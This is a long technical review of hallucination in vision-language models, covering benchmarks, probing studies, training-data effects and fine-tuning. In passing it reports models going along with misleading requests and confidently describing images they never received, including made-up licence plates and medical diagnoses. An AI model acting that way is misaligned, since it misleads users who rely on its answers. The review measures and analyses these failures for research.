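Averages can also hide large differences between species. On the pictures of weasels and their relatives that an expert had relabelled, InternVL3.5 and GPT-4o identified all 65 domestic ferrets from the closed list, Qwen3-VL identified 43% and LLaVA-OneVision none. Yet LLaVA-OneVision recognised 65% of the minks, compared with 38% for InternVL3.5. A test with many ferrets would make LLaVA-OneVision look very poor at identifying small mammals. Some of its failures may also be due to naming, since the answer "ferret" would not match the listed name "domestic ferret".

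### GPT-5, Gemini 3 and their competitors

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of models on its benchmark, UniHall. The benchmark has 900 yes-or-no questions and 1,270 open ones, grouped by whether they test for errors about objects, instructions or knowledge. The table gives some of the published hallucination rates in percent. "Existence" covers questions about whether an object is there, and "sycophancy" means going along with a misleading request.

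| Model | Overall | Yes-or-no | Open | Existence | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8 | 18.0 | 38.1 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 21.0 | 40.2 | 22.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7 | 23.4 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 34.6 | 19.2 | 45.5 | 20.5 | 30.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 37.5 | 21.1 | 49.1 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
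| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.8 | 18.9 | 52.9 | 22.5 | 33.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 43.9 | 20.5 | 60.5 | 21.5 | 16.0 |

On UniHall's yes-or-no questions, all nine models have hallucination rates between 18.0% and 23.4%, and the older LLaVA-1.6 does slightly better than GPT-5.2. On the open questions, LLaVA-1.6's rate is nearly twice GPT-5.2's. An evaluation using only the yes-or-no questions would therefore show little difference between the families.

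The ranking also depends on the kind of error. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lowest rates of existence and sycophancy errors, although GPT-5.1 is better overall. InternVL3.5-38B almost never gave an answer outside the permitted list in the ImageNet test, but it has one of the highest error rates here. A family can be good at keeping to the permitted answers but poor at making true statements, or the reverse.

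Differences in size don't explain the spread. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the overall rate ranges from 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL to 45.2% for the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6, with InternVL3.5 at 42.2%. InternVL3.5's rate is only 3.4 points lower at 38 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 has a higher rate (47.3%) than the smaller versions. This is fairly good evidence that the families really differ on these questions, whatever the cause.

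It is less clear that the questions measure hallucination. The published accuracy and hallucination rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B add up to 100%, so every wrong answer was counted as a hallucination. Zhou and colleagues also compared their automatic verdicts with human ones. Their agreement figures imply that human annotators found hallucinations in about 31% of the sample, while the automatic measure flagged about 51%, and that the annotators agreed with only 55% of those flags. The rates in the table are therefore probably too high.

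The hallucination rates in the table may be too high by different amounts for different families. Zhou and colleagues point out that Gemini writes longer answers, which give the automatic measure more chances to flag a correct statement as a hallucination. When they split the answers into single claims and measured the share that were false, Gemini was not much worse than GPT. But dividing by the number of claims tends to favour long answers, and the two claim-based measures agreed even less with human judgements (kappa of 0.34 and 0.29, against 0.48 for the rate in the table). It is still unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro hallucinates more than GPT-5.1.

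Zhou and colleagues also suggest that training for stronger reasoning can weaken a model's grasp of facts, because GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The evidence is weak. With 2,170 questions, the 1.8-point difference between the GPT models could easily be chance, and the 2.9-point difference between the Qwen models is barely larger than the margin of error. Qwen3-VL-8B was worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at resisting misleading requests, but it made fewer errors about references, at 19.5% against 38.5%. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 32.0% against 35.4%.

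Comparable figures are scarce for still newer models. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers disallowed requests that combine text and images. The card's hallucination section uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither section gives a rate of false statements about images. OpenAI also warns that the conversations are unusually hard cases, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

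Anthropic called its Claude Fable 5 the new state of the art for visual tasks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* agrees that Anthropic is now level with OpenAI, and notes that leading models until recently struggled to read an analogue clock or count the items in a picture. Better performance on such tasks should remove some causes of false answers, but it doesn't show how a model responds when the requested detail is missing from the picture.

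### Effects of longer reasoning

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The cleanest way to measure the effect on hallucination is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model, as Zhou and colleagues did with two versions of MiMo-VL-7B. Reasoning lowered the overall hallucination rate from 39.6% to 36.2% in the version before reinforcement learning, but only from 37.5% to 37.0% in the version after it.

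The overall change in the later version was small, but errors about attributes such as colour fell from 34.4% to 29.0%, while failures to refuse rose from 90.5% to 98.0%. Longer reasoning may therefore help users who ask about visible details but leave those whose requests should be refused worse off. Reasoning also had no consistent effect on the lookalike questions in PVFH-Bench.

An error in the reasoning can end up in the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) used CHAIR to measure invented objects in the reasoning and the answer, and found that the two rates were strongly correlated (above 0.96). Invented objects were about five times as common in passages of loose association, which the paper calls "divergent thinking", as in normal reasoning. The paper concludes that hallucinations start in the reasoning and spread to the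 answer. The correlation alone can't establish this, since poor recognition of a picture would produce errors in both, but the paper also examined how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the reasoning.

Longer reasoning also affects hallucination detection. One common warning sign is high entropy in the answer, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested this signal on the same data for the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The AUC was 0.899 for the ordinary version but 0.492, no better than chance, for the reasoning version, presumably because the reasoning has already determined the answer, right or wrong, by the time the model writes it. Entropy within the reasoning (0.786) and the length of the reasoning (0.776) worked better. A detector tuned on one model may therefore be useless on another, even within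 the same family.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude with questions about a written context and found a partly similar result. Extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on directly observable facts from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about causes and effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Only a test with images could show whether this holds for vision.

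### Answers about images that aren't there

A user may forget to attach a picture, or the upload may fail. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond in these cases using Phantom-0, a set of questions about images in 20 categories, with all the images removed. They counted how often a model confidently described visual details without mentioning that it had no image.

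GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants all described images they had not received in more than 60% of cases on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark prompts raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Some newer versions had higher rates than their predecessors. The invented details included licence plates and medical diagnoses, so a failed upload of a skin photograph could lead to a report of melanoma.

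Models may have improved since then. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 93.8% for handling missing context, up from 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The summary doesn't limit this score to images.

The same behaviour can distort comparisons between families on ordinary benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues calculated a "mirage score" for four models on six benchmarks:

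mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. If a model gets 80% of a benchmark right and has a mirage score of 75%, it would get 60% right without any images, so the images add only 20 points. A family can therefore lead the ranking because its language model is better at exploiting clues in the questions. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the test questions, it scored higher than all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

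The wording of the prompt affects the result of this check. Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess gave clearly lower accuracy than leaving the image out without comment. A test that asks the model to guess would therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Give every model the same prompt, with the same number of pictures per request and the pictures in random order. If one model can't accept the prompt, shorten it for all of them.
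2. Enforce the output format for every model or for none. If the interface of only one model allows it, publish that model's results without enforcement too.
3. Choose one matching rule in advance, including the judge model or text encoder, and have people check a sample of its verdicts for each family.
4. Compare models of similar size and age, and test at least two sizes from each family if possible. The difference within a family then gives a sense of how large a difference between families has to be before it means much.
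5. Record the exact version of each model and whether it wrote out its reasoning.
6. Use several datasets and at least one open-answer test. Run the questions once without the pictures and without changing the prompt.
7. Repeat the runs for any model whose answers vary, and compare models picture by picture.
8. Report misclassifications, hallucinations, irrelevant answers, out-of-list answers, refusals and over-general answers separately, together with the average length of the answers. A false positive rate also needs the recall beside it.

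The comparison in step 7 needs only two counts. If model A alone is right on b pictures, model B alone is right on c, and there are n pictures in total, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of error of about

2 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose model A is right and model B is wrong on 40 of 625 pictures, and the reverse is true on 20. A then leads by 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the lead is probably real. If both models are right about three-quarters of the time and the tester compares only their overall scores, the margin of error is nearly five points and the same lead could be due to chance.

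## Finding why one family fails more than another

Model families differ in several parts at once, so researchers have learned more about the causes of failure by examining the internals of a single model, or by training versions of it that differ in one respect, than by comparing families. Much of this work uses LLaVA-1.5 because its weights and training data are public.

### Is the visual information lost?

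Without a list of labels, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 usually fails to write the right ImageNet label, although its encoder separates the classes well. Perhaps a later part of the model loses the information. A probe can test this. It is a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, records the vector h at one point in the model for many labelled pictures, and trains a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k. The probe picks the class with the highest value of

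wₖ · h + bₖ

Its accuracy on new pictures shows how well the vectors at that point separate the classes.

Zhang and colleagues trained such a probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer and a similar linear classifier on its encoder, CLIP. The table compares them with the model's own answers, in percent:

| | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, no list | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
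| Most probable label, with guidance | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| Probe on the last layer | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 97.3 |
| Linear classifier on the encoder | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |

The model names 5.9% of the flowers correctly, but the probe identifies 96.2% of them from the last layer. Lost information can therefore explain only a small part of the failures, about two percentage points on flowers and eight on ImageNet. Even the information behind those eight points may still be present, because a linear probe can miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

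These probes used the average of the vectors for all tokens. Another probe used only the last token, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. It scored 76.9% on ImageNet, so the information also reaches that position.

However, a probe learns from labelled pictures, so it can link a pattern of numbers to "guinea pig" even if the model itself has never connected that pattern with those words. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or connects it with the name. For the same reason, the 77.1% should be compared with the 85.2% of a classifier that learned from the same labels, rather than with the 74.8% that CLIP reached without such training.

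### Does the model use the information?

Activation patching can show which components affect the answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to five models from four families, using POPE's adversarial questions. They ran each model normally, then added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce its accuracy to chance, and finally restored the original output of one component while leaving the noise in place. The effect of that component is

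Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy)

where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one.

In every model, one group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, supported the correct answer when the model was right. When the model hallucinated, restoring the same components pushed it towards the wrong answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence was present, but that the model's expectations from language had taken over the components that normally carry it. That is possible, but a mistake in perception would produce the same pattern. If the encoder represents a helmet as a cap, restoring the visual signal also brings back the wrong answer.

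A second group of components had more influence when the models hallucinated. Weakening their outputs reduced hallucination by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points, while weakening random components didn't help. Weakening this group also reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the five models, but had little effect on errors about attributes in most of the models. Different kinds of hallucination may therefore have different causes even within one model.

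The five models hallucinated at similar rates, from 12.6% to 15.9%, so the experiment can't explain why one family does worse than another. The layer-by-layer patterns differed between models, and those of InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B were no more alike than those of models from different families. The paper suggests that the two-group organisation comes from training rather than architecture, but this is a guess because it didn't examine any model before instruction tuning.

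### When the encoder is the weak part

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a different result for medical images in *Lost in the Hype*. They tested 14 medical vision-language models on breast ultrasound, lung CT scans for COVID-19 and children's chest X-rays for pneumonia. The probe they put after every layer was a two-layer network instead of a linear classifier.

The connector hardly changed the probe's accuracy. In the language model, accuracy sometimes dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, sometimes stayed level and sometimes declined. On the X-rays, accuracy sometimes fell from layer to layer even inside the encoder.

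To compare models, Zhu and colleagues gave the encoder, connector and language model of each one a "feature health score":

P_end · (1 + ln(P_end / √(P_start · P_min))) · exp(−0.2 · V / P_end)

P_start, P_end and P_min are the probe's accuracy at the part's first, last and worst layer, and V is the sum of the changes from layer to layer. The score is higher when accuracy improves across the layers and lower when it fluctuates. On the CT scans, the gap between the best and worst scores was 8 points for connectors, 19 for language models and 25 for encoders. The paper concludes that encoders and language models are the main bottlenecks.

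The score is a poor basis for that conclusion. A part that raises accuracy steadily from 60% to 85% scores 108, while one that starts at 85% and stays there scores 85, although both pass on equally good information. Connectors have few layers, so accuracy has little room to improve or fluctuate within them, and their scores were bound to vary less. The flat accuracy curves are better evidence that the connectors did little harm.

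A second experiment on two of the models is more informative. It compares the whole model after training on the task, a probe on the encoder's output, and the encoder alone after ordinary training as a classifier. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Model | What gives the answer | Ultrasound | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL | whole model | 86.0 | 81.3 | 73.7 |
| | probe on the encoder | 84.7 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
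| | encoder trained as classifier | 89.3 | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | whole model | 89.3 | 83.7 | 70.0 |
| | probe on the encoder | 86.0 | 81.3 | 69.9 |
| | encoder trained as classifier | 93.3 | 89.1 | 85.2 |

Training the encoder directly adds about 15 points on the X-rays. The smaller gains are less certain. The ultrasound scores are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 pictures, so a gain of 3.3 points would mean only five more correct answers. On the X-rays, a program that always answered "pneumonia" might score nearly as well as the whole models, since 73% of the pictures in the dataset show pneumonia.

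Zhu and colleagues blame the training objective because they think learning to generate text gives the encoder less useful features than learning to classify. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found text generation just as effective. When they trained LLaVA-1.5's connector to generate ImageNet labels, the model scored 85.7%, compared with 85.2% for the linear classifier on CLIP.

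The two studies agree better than it seems. Zhang and colleagues left the encoder unchanged for both of their scores. In the medical study, the whole model and the probe on its encoder also score within 3.4 points of each other in all six cases, so the language model uses the encoder's output about as well as a classifier does. The big gain comes from training the encoder. CLIP already separates everyday objects well, so there is little to gain there, but X-rays probably look very different from most of its training images.

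It is less clear whether the text objective prevents the encoder from learning. In two other models, letting the encoder learn during text training changed accuracy by −2.0 to +4.3 points. These results are consistent with the text objective preventing learning, but the runs used LoRA, which also limits how much the encoder can change. A fair test would put the same limits on encoder updates under both objectives.

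Specialised medical training made little difference either. After the same further training on the three tasks, medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were on average 0.6 to 1.4 points better than the original. One medical version of Gemma-3-4B was 1.7 points worse than the original and another was 1.2 points better.

### Classes that the training data rarely names

LLaVA-1.5 may fail to name an object it has the information to recognise because the name was rare in its training data. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name occurs in that data. The model's accuracy was 82.7% for classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% for those with fewer than ten. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both put the classes in the same order. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes showed no such correlation, so the rare classes aren't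 simply harder to see.

This is strong evidence of a link, but it does not explain the link. Rare class names are often technical or unusual terms that the language model would also have seen less often in ordinary text. The model may recognise an electric ray but call it a fish because "fish" is the more familiar word.

Further training is a better test. Training only the connector between the encoder and language model on labelled pictures raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 5.9% to 97.6% on flowers and from 0.0% to 90.4% on cars. After training on ImageNet, the strong correlation between accuracy and class frequency disappeared. The model's design therefore doesn't prevent it from classifying as well as its encoder. But the training also taught it the official wording of each label, so not all of the improvement can count as better recognition. Before this training, the right label was already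 the most probable for 48.8% of the car pictures.

Another experiment helps to separate learning class names from learning the answer format. The model trained on captions that contained the class name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass", instead of bare labels. It reached 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars, so it didn't need practice with short answers to score this well.

The other used ImageWikiQA, 2,000 multiple-choice questions about pictured objects that the questions don't name. A picture of a guinea pig might come with a question about the animal's native region. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 38.0% to 49.8% when ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures were added to its instruction data. The original model scored 55.9% when the question included the class name, so the extra training closed about two-thirds of the gap between its scores with and without the name. The model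 wasn't asked for labels, so it must have become better at identifying the objects or at connecting them with information it had learned.

These results explain which classes LLaVA-1.5 misses. To explain why it does worse than another family, a researcher would need counts from both models' training data, which many developers don't publish. With access to the weights, a tester can instead train both models on the same labelled pictures and see whether the gap closes. Leaving some classes out of the training is useful because, if accuracy on those rises too, the models have probably learned to give more specific answers, as when training on birds made Qwen2.5-VL's answers about cars more specific.

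### The answer format that instruction tuning teaches

Instruction data also teaches a model how long its answers should be. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed InstructBLIP a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car. They asked whether this was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, but InstructBLIP answered only "yes".

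They give two reasons. Much of InstructBLIP's data came from question-answering datasets with very short answers, and the prompts, such as "Q: … A: …", didn't say that the answer should be short. The model could therefore learn to be brief whatever the request. InstructBLIP's developers also kept the language model fixed during instruction tuning, so the connector's output had to control the length of the answer. The two recipes differ in many ways:

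| | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 336 × 336 |
| Connector | trainable queries | two-layer network |
| Image-text pairs for alignment | 129 million | 558,000 |
| Instruction examples | 1.2 million | 665,000 |
| Parts trained on instructions | connector | connector and language model |
| Prompt for short answers | format often unclear | "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" |

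The explanation is plausible, but Liu, Li and colleagues got their evidence by changing the original LLaVA step by step. They didn't retrain InstructBLIP with clearer prompts or with a trainable language model. MME, in the table below, is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and MM-Vet uses free-text answers.

| Change, added to all those above it | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 809.6 | 25.5 |
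| Short-answer questions from VQA-v2 | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| Sentence stating the answer format | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |
| Two-layer connector | 1,355.2 | 27.8 |
| Questions on general knowledge and text in images | 1,377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about parts of the image | 1,426.5 | 30.8 |
| Image size raised from 224 to 336 pixels | 1,450.0 | 30.3 |
| Questions from GQA | 1,469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations | 1,510.7 | 31.1 |
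| 13-billion-parameter language model | 1,531.3 | 36.1 |

The first two changes account for 71% of the total gain on MME. The VQA-v2 questions taught content as well as format, but the second change only added a sentence to the prompts and still raised the score by 127 points. A large part of the original LLaVA's deficit on MME therefore came from how it answered. Liu, Li and colleagues note that it tended to answer "yes" because its training data lacked yes-or-no questions. The added sentence slightly lowered the MM-Vet score, however, and the gain from each change could differ if the changes were made in another order.

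InstructBLIP's captions in the EMT test may have the same cause as the short answers it is known for, though the two seem to conflict. In both cases, the request had little influence on the form of the answer, which may instead have matched the training examples that most resembled the prompt.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model makes up an answer. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, Liu, Li and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to answer "Unanswerable" when the picture didn't contain enough information. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. A change like this needs no training, so it is worth trying before looking for deeper causes. If a clearer prompt removes most of the difference between two families, they differed mainly in how they answer by default.

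Very few examples are needed to change those habits. In *Vision-Flan*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a LLaVA-type model on 187 tasks with human-made labels, and it gave short answers. It scored only 38.5 on LLaVA-Bench, which rewards detailed and helpful replies. Training on another 1,000 examples, written by GPT-4, raised that score to 78.3, but the model's results on broad tests of ability fell slightly. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) proposes a way to isolate style. It rewrites the 158,000 conversations in LLaVA-1.5's data, about a quarter of the visual instructions, to match the language model's own writing style.

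### Errors in machine-written data

GPT-4 wrote those conversations from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the pictures, so it sometimes described things that weren't there. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 28.1% of the sentences mention an absent object. It used an object detector to find these errors, so the figure includes the detector's mistakes.

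The cleaning method splits each description into small claims and turns each claim into a question. Three vision-language models answer the question from the picture, and another program scores how well their answers agree with the original claim. If the average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT removes the claim. This reduced the share of sentences that mention objects not in the picture to 8.3%.

Training on the original LLaVA data had made MiniGPT-4 better at benchmark tasks but also more prone to hallucination. With the improved data, hallucination was 44.6% lower. But the final dataset also contained new examples that placed objects in unusual scenes, to weaken learned associations such as the one between roads and cars. Cleaning had also shortened the average description from 96 to 88 words, and shorter descriptions leave less room for error. The 44.6% reduction therefore can't be attributed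 to removing wrong sentences alone.

Liu, Li and colleagues doubt that a few errors in the data matter much. They report that hallucination in detailed descriptions fell substantially when they raised the image size to 448 pixels without cleaning the data. They suggest that a model learns to invent details when its training descriptions mention things too small for it to see. A correct description can then be as harmful as a wrong one, because it also trains the model to produce details without evidence. The idea is attractive, but the paper gives no figures for the descriptions, and the POPE scores barely changed.

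The same dataset may suit one model family but harm another whose encoder captures less detail. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) argues that hallucinations are specific to each model, which would make a single corrective dataset less useful.

### Too many questions with the answer yes

The evidence for one-sided data as an explanation is stronger. Xu and colleagues trained models on between 100 and 158,000 GPT-4-generated examples from the LLaVA data. Models trained on more examples answered yes more often on POPE, even when the object asked about was absent.

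The developers of LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 requests written by GPT-4, tried to correct this with negative examples. These ask about absent objects, give real objects the wrong attributes or change facts such as names and dates. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, they varied the share of negative examples and tested the models on yes-or-no questions:

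- With only positive examples, the model got fewer than one in ten of the negative questions right.
- With two positive examples for every negative one, it got at least half of the negative questions right, and 95% of the positive ones.
- With equal numbers, it got at least 80% of the negative questions right and 92% of the positive ones.
- With only negative examples, it got 10% of the positive questions right.

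Up to about an equal mix, the gain on negative questions is far larger than the small loss on positive ones. The model can therefore learn to say no and still recognise what is there. The test questions came from the same dataset, so the gain on other questions may be smaller.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained mPLUG-Owl after replacing only the LLaVA part of its data with LRV-Instruction. Accuracy rose from 52% to 86% on the random version of POPE, but only from 60% to 65% on the adversarial version, where the absent objects are plausible. The swap also changed several things at once, since LRV-Instruction covers 16 kinds of task instead of three and keeps its answers under 30 words.

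LRV-Instruction contains errors too. Ten annotators found only 85% of a sample of its answers acceptable, but training on it still reduced hallucination. For these early models, a lack of negative examples probably did more harm than a moderate number of mistakes.

Human-made labels avoid some of these problems. The model that Xu and colleagues trained on 187 tasks has the same encoder, type of connector and language model as the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. It averaged 87.2% over the four EMT datasets, compared with 73.3% for LLaVA-1.5. The difference must come from training, but not necessarily from the human labels, because the new data was also larger and more varied. It also included tasks such as naming objects and identifying car models, which are good practice for this kind of test.

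### The language model

Zhai and colleagues suspected that LENS's language model caused its failures, but LENS also differed from the other models in its encoder and training, so the comparison wasn't a controlled test. In their results, the larger LLaVA usually did better than the smaller one, but the larger InstructBLIP did not.

A controlled test swaps the language model and keeps everything else the same. Liu, Li and colleagues did this with four language models based on LLaMA or its successor, LLaMA 2. The LLaMA 2 models were generally better. Vicuna 1.5, which is based on LLaMA 2, did much better on a Chinese benchmark than Vicuna 1.3, although both were trained on the same conversations. The language model therefore affects what the combined model can do, but this experiment mostly measured general ability.

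For classification, it is useful to compare the two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one with Vicuna and one with Mistral. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Mistral version scored 32.3% on ImageNet without a list of labels in the prompt, against 29.4% for the Vicuna version. With all the labels in the prompt, the Mistral version led by 10.7 points on Caltech101. The language model may matter more when the prompt contains a list, because the model then has to read the list and copy from it. Both versions scored far below CLIP on ImageNet.

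### Changing one part at a time

Several of these experiments also measured POPE scores before and after a single change. The first two rows give F1 on the adversarial version, and the others give the overall score that Xu and colleagues report.

| Change | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model enlarged from 7 to 13 billion parameters | Liu, Li and colleagues | 84.2 | 84.5 |
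| Image size raised from 336 to 448 pixels | Liu, Li and colleagues | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| 10 training tasks replaced by 187, with about 100,000 examples in both cases | Xu and colleagues | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| Instruction tuning of the connector only | Xu and colleagues | 51.9 | 83.3 |
| Instruction tuning of the language model only | Xu and colleagues | 51.9 | 85.6 |
| Instruction tuning of both | Xu and colleagues | 51.9 | 85.9 |
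| 1,000 examples from GPT-4 added afterwards | Xu and colleagues | 85.9 | 86.1 |

For simple questions about objects, instruction tuning itself makes by far the largest difference, and it hardly matters which part of the model the developers train. The choice matters more on MME, where training the connector alone gave 1,107 points, compared with 1,496 for the language model alone. The number of training tasks also mattered far more on MME, where going from 10 to 187 raised the score from 724 to 1,314.

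The small differences on POPE don't prove that the other changes are harmless or useless, because F1 can stay almost the same when the false positive rate changes a lot. Scores from different papers are also hard to combine. Xu and colleagues report a POPE score of 83.6 for LLaVA-1.5, 2.3 points below their own model. LLaVA-1.5's developers published F1 scores that average 85.9, which would eliminate that lead.

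These comparisons all involve small models from 2023 and 2024. Few people outside a large laboratory could repeat Qwen3-VL's training on two trillion tokens with one ingredient removed. For models of that size, a tester has to rely mainly on probes, prompt changes and small amounts of further training.

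## Checking what further fine-tuning does to a model's answers

A company that wants a vision-language model to identify birds or count stock usually trains an existing model further on that task. This training can also change how the model answers everything else, and a tester who checks only the new task won't notice. Losses on other tasks are usually called forgetting, even though the model may recognise as much as before and only produce different words. An output shift is a change in which words a model tends to produce, regardless of what it has recognised in the image.

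### LLaVA after one to three epochs

Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA further on each of the four EMT datasets, for one to three epochs (passes through the training data). Every training answer had the same form, such as "The object is a(n) airplane." They trained either the connector alone or the connector and, through LoRA, the language model. These are accuracies in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3.5 as the judge:

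| Trained on | Parts trained | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | – | – | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | connector | 1 | 90.5 | 47.3 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | connector | 3 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | connector and LoRA | 1 | 89.9 | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | connector | 1 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | connector | 3 | 31.5 | 83.9 | 22.6 |
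| CIFAR-100 | connector and LoRA | 1 | 3.3 | 84.5 | 13.2 |
| miniImagenet | connector | 1 | 49.5 | 38.1 | 68.7 |
| miniImagenet | connector | 3 | 39.0 | 25.0 | 77.7 |
| miniImagenet | connector and LoRA | 1 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 88.8 |
| MNIST | connector | 1 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| MNIST | connector and LoRA | 1 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Fine-tuning only the connector for one epoch improved accuracy on the other colour datasets in five of six cases. Most of the improvement was probably in the form of the answers, although Zhai and colleagues think the connector had become better at matching visual features to words. In the four cases for which they also published text-embedding scores, the judge's scores rose by 8 to 21 points, while the embedding scores changed by between −1 and +3. Under the embedding rule, the original model had already received credit for a right word in a clumsy reply.

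By the third epoch, three of the six scores had fallen below those of the original model. With LoRA, most of the other scores collapsed within one epoch. The exception is miniImagenet, where the versions trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed close to the original 14.1%. But the embedding rule gives the CIFAR-10 version only 3.5% there, down from 28.4%, so GPT-3.5 was probably accepting "dog" for many different breeds.

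LoRA wasn't always more harmful than fine-tuning the connector alone. After three epochs on digits, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 38.1% on CIFAR-10 with LoRA and 22.6% with connector-only fine-tuning.

The test images were a random fifth of the training images. High scores on the dataset a model has just trained on may therefore be partly due to memorisation. The losses on the other datasets don't have this problem, because the model hadn't trained on those images.

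### Which of the strange answers are fabrications?

The LoRA version trained on digits produced the answer "The airplane is 8." The object is right, and the rest is left over from the training answers. This seems better labelled a format failure, because the "8" makes no intelligible claim about the picture, though a strict tester could count it as unsupported content.

The LoRA version trained on miniImagenet for one epoch called a cat a "black-footed ferret", a deer a "white wolf" and a frog a "rhinoceros beetle". All three are misclassifications that use labels from the wrong list. It also called a truck a "garbage truck", which may be correct. The connector-only version got the cat, deer and frog right after the same amount of training.

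Zhai and colleagues also counted how a version trained on CIFAR-10 (LoRA, three epochs) answered miniImagenet pictures. These are its most common answers for five of the ten classes they list:

| Official label | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Tibetan mastiff | dog 98.3%, horse 1.7% |
| French bulldog | dog 94.6%, cat 3.6%, deer 0.9% |
| African hunting dog | dog 62.1%, deer 24.2%, bird 6.1% |
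| Arctic fox | dog 73.5%, cat 17.7%, deer 4.4% |
| Aircraft carrier | ship 75.2%, airplane 24.8% |

Zhai and colleagues call this pattern hallucination, but hardly any of these answers are fabrications in the ordinary sense. A Tibetan mastiff is a dog and an aircraft carrier is a ship, so "dog" and "ship" are true but too general. For the eight dog classes in their list, "dog" makes up 89% of the answers on average. Calling an Arctic fox a dog is a misclassification, and "airplane" may describe something on the carrier's deck. They selected the ten classes as illustrations, though, so the shares may differ for the other 90.

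They also conclude, more convincingly, that the model still has the visual information. It picks the CIFAR-10 class that looks most like the object, which it could hardly do if it no longer distinguished ships from dogs.

### The minority-collapse account

Zhai and colleagues explain forgetting with a theorem about ordinary classifiers, which have one weight vector per class in their last layer. Suppose some classes have many more training examples than others. As the ratio grows without limit, the weight vectors of any two rare classes k and k′ become identical:

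wₖ − wₖ′ → 0

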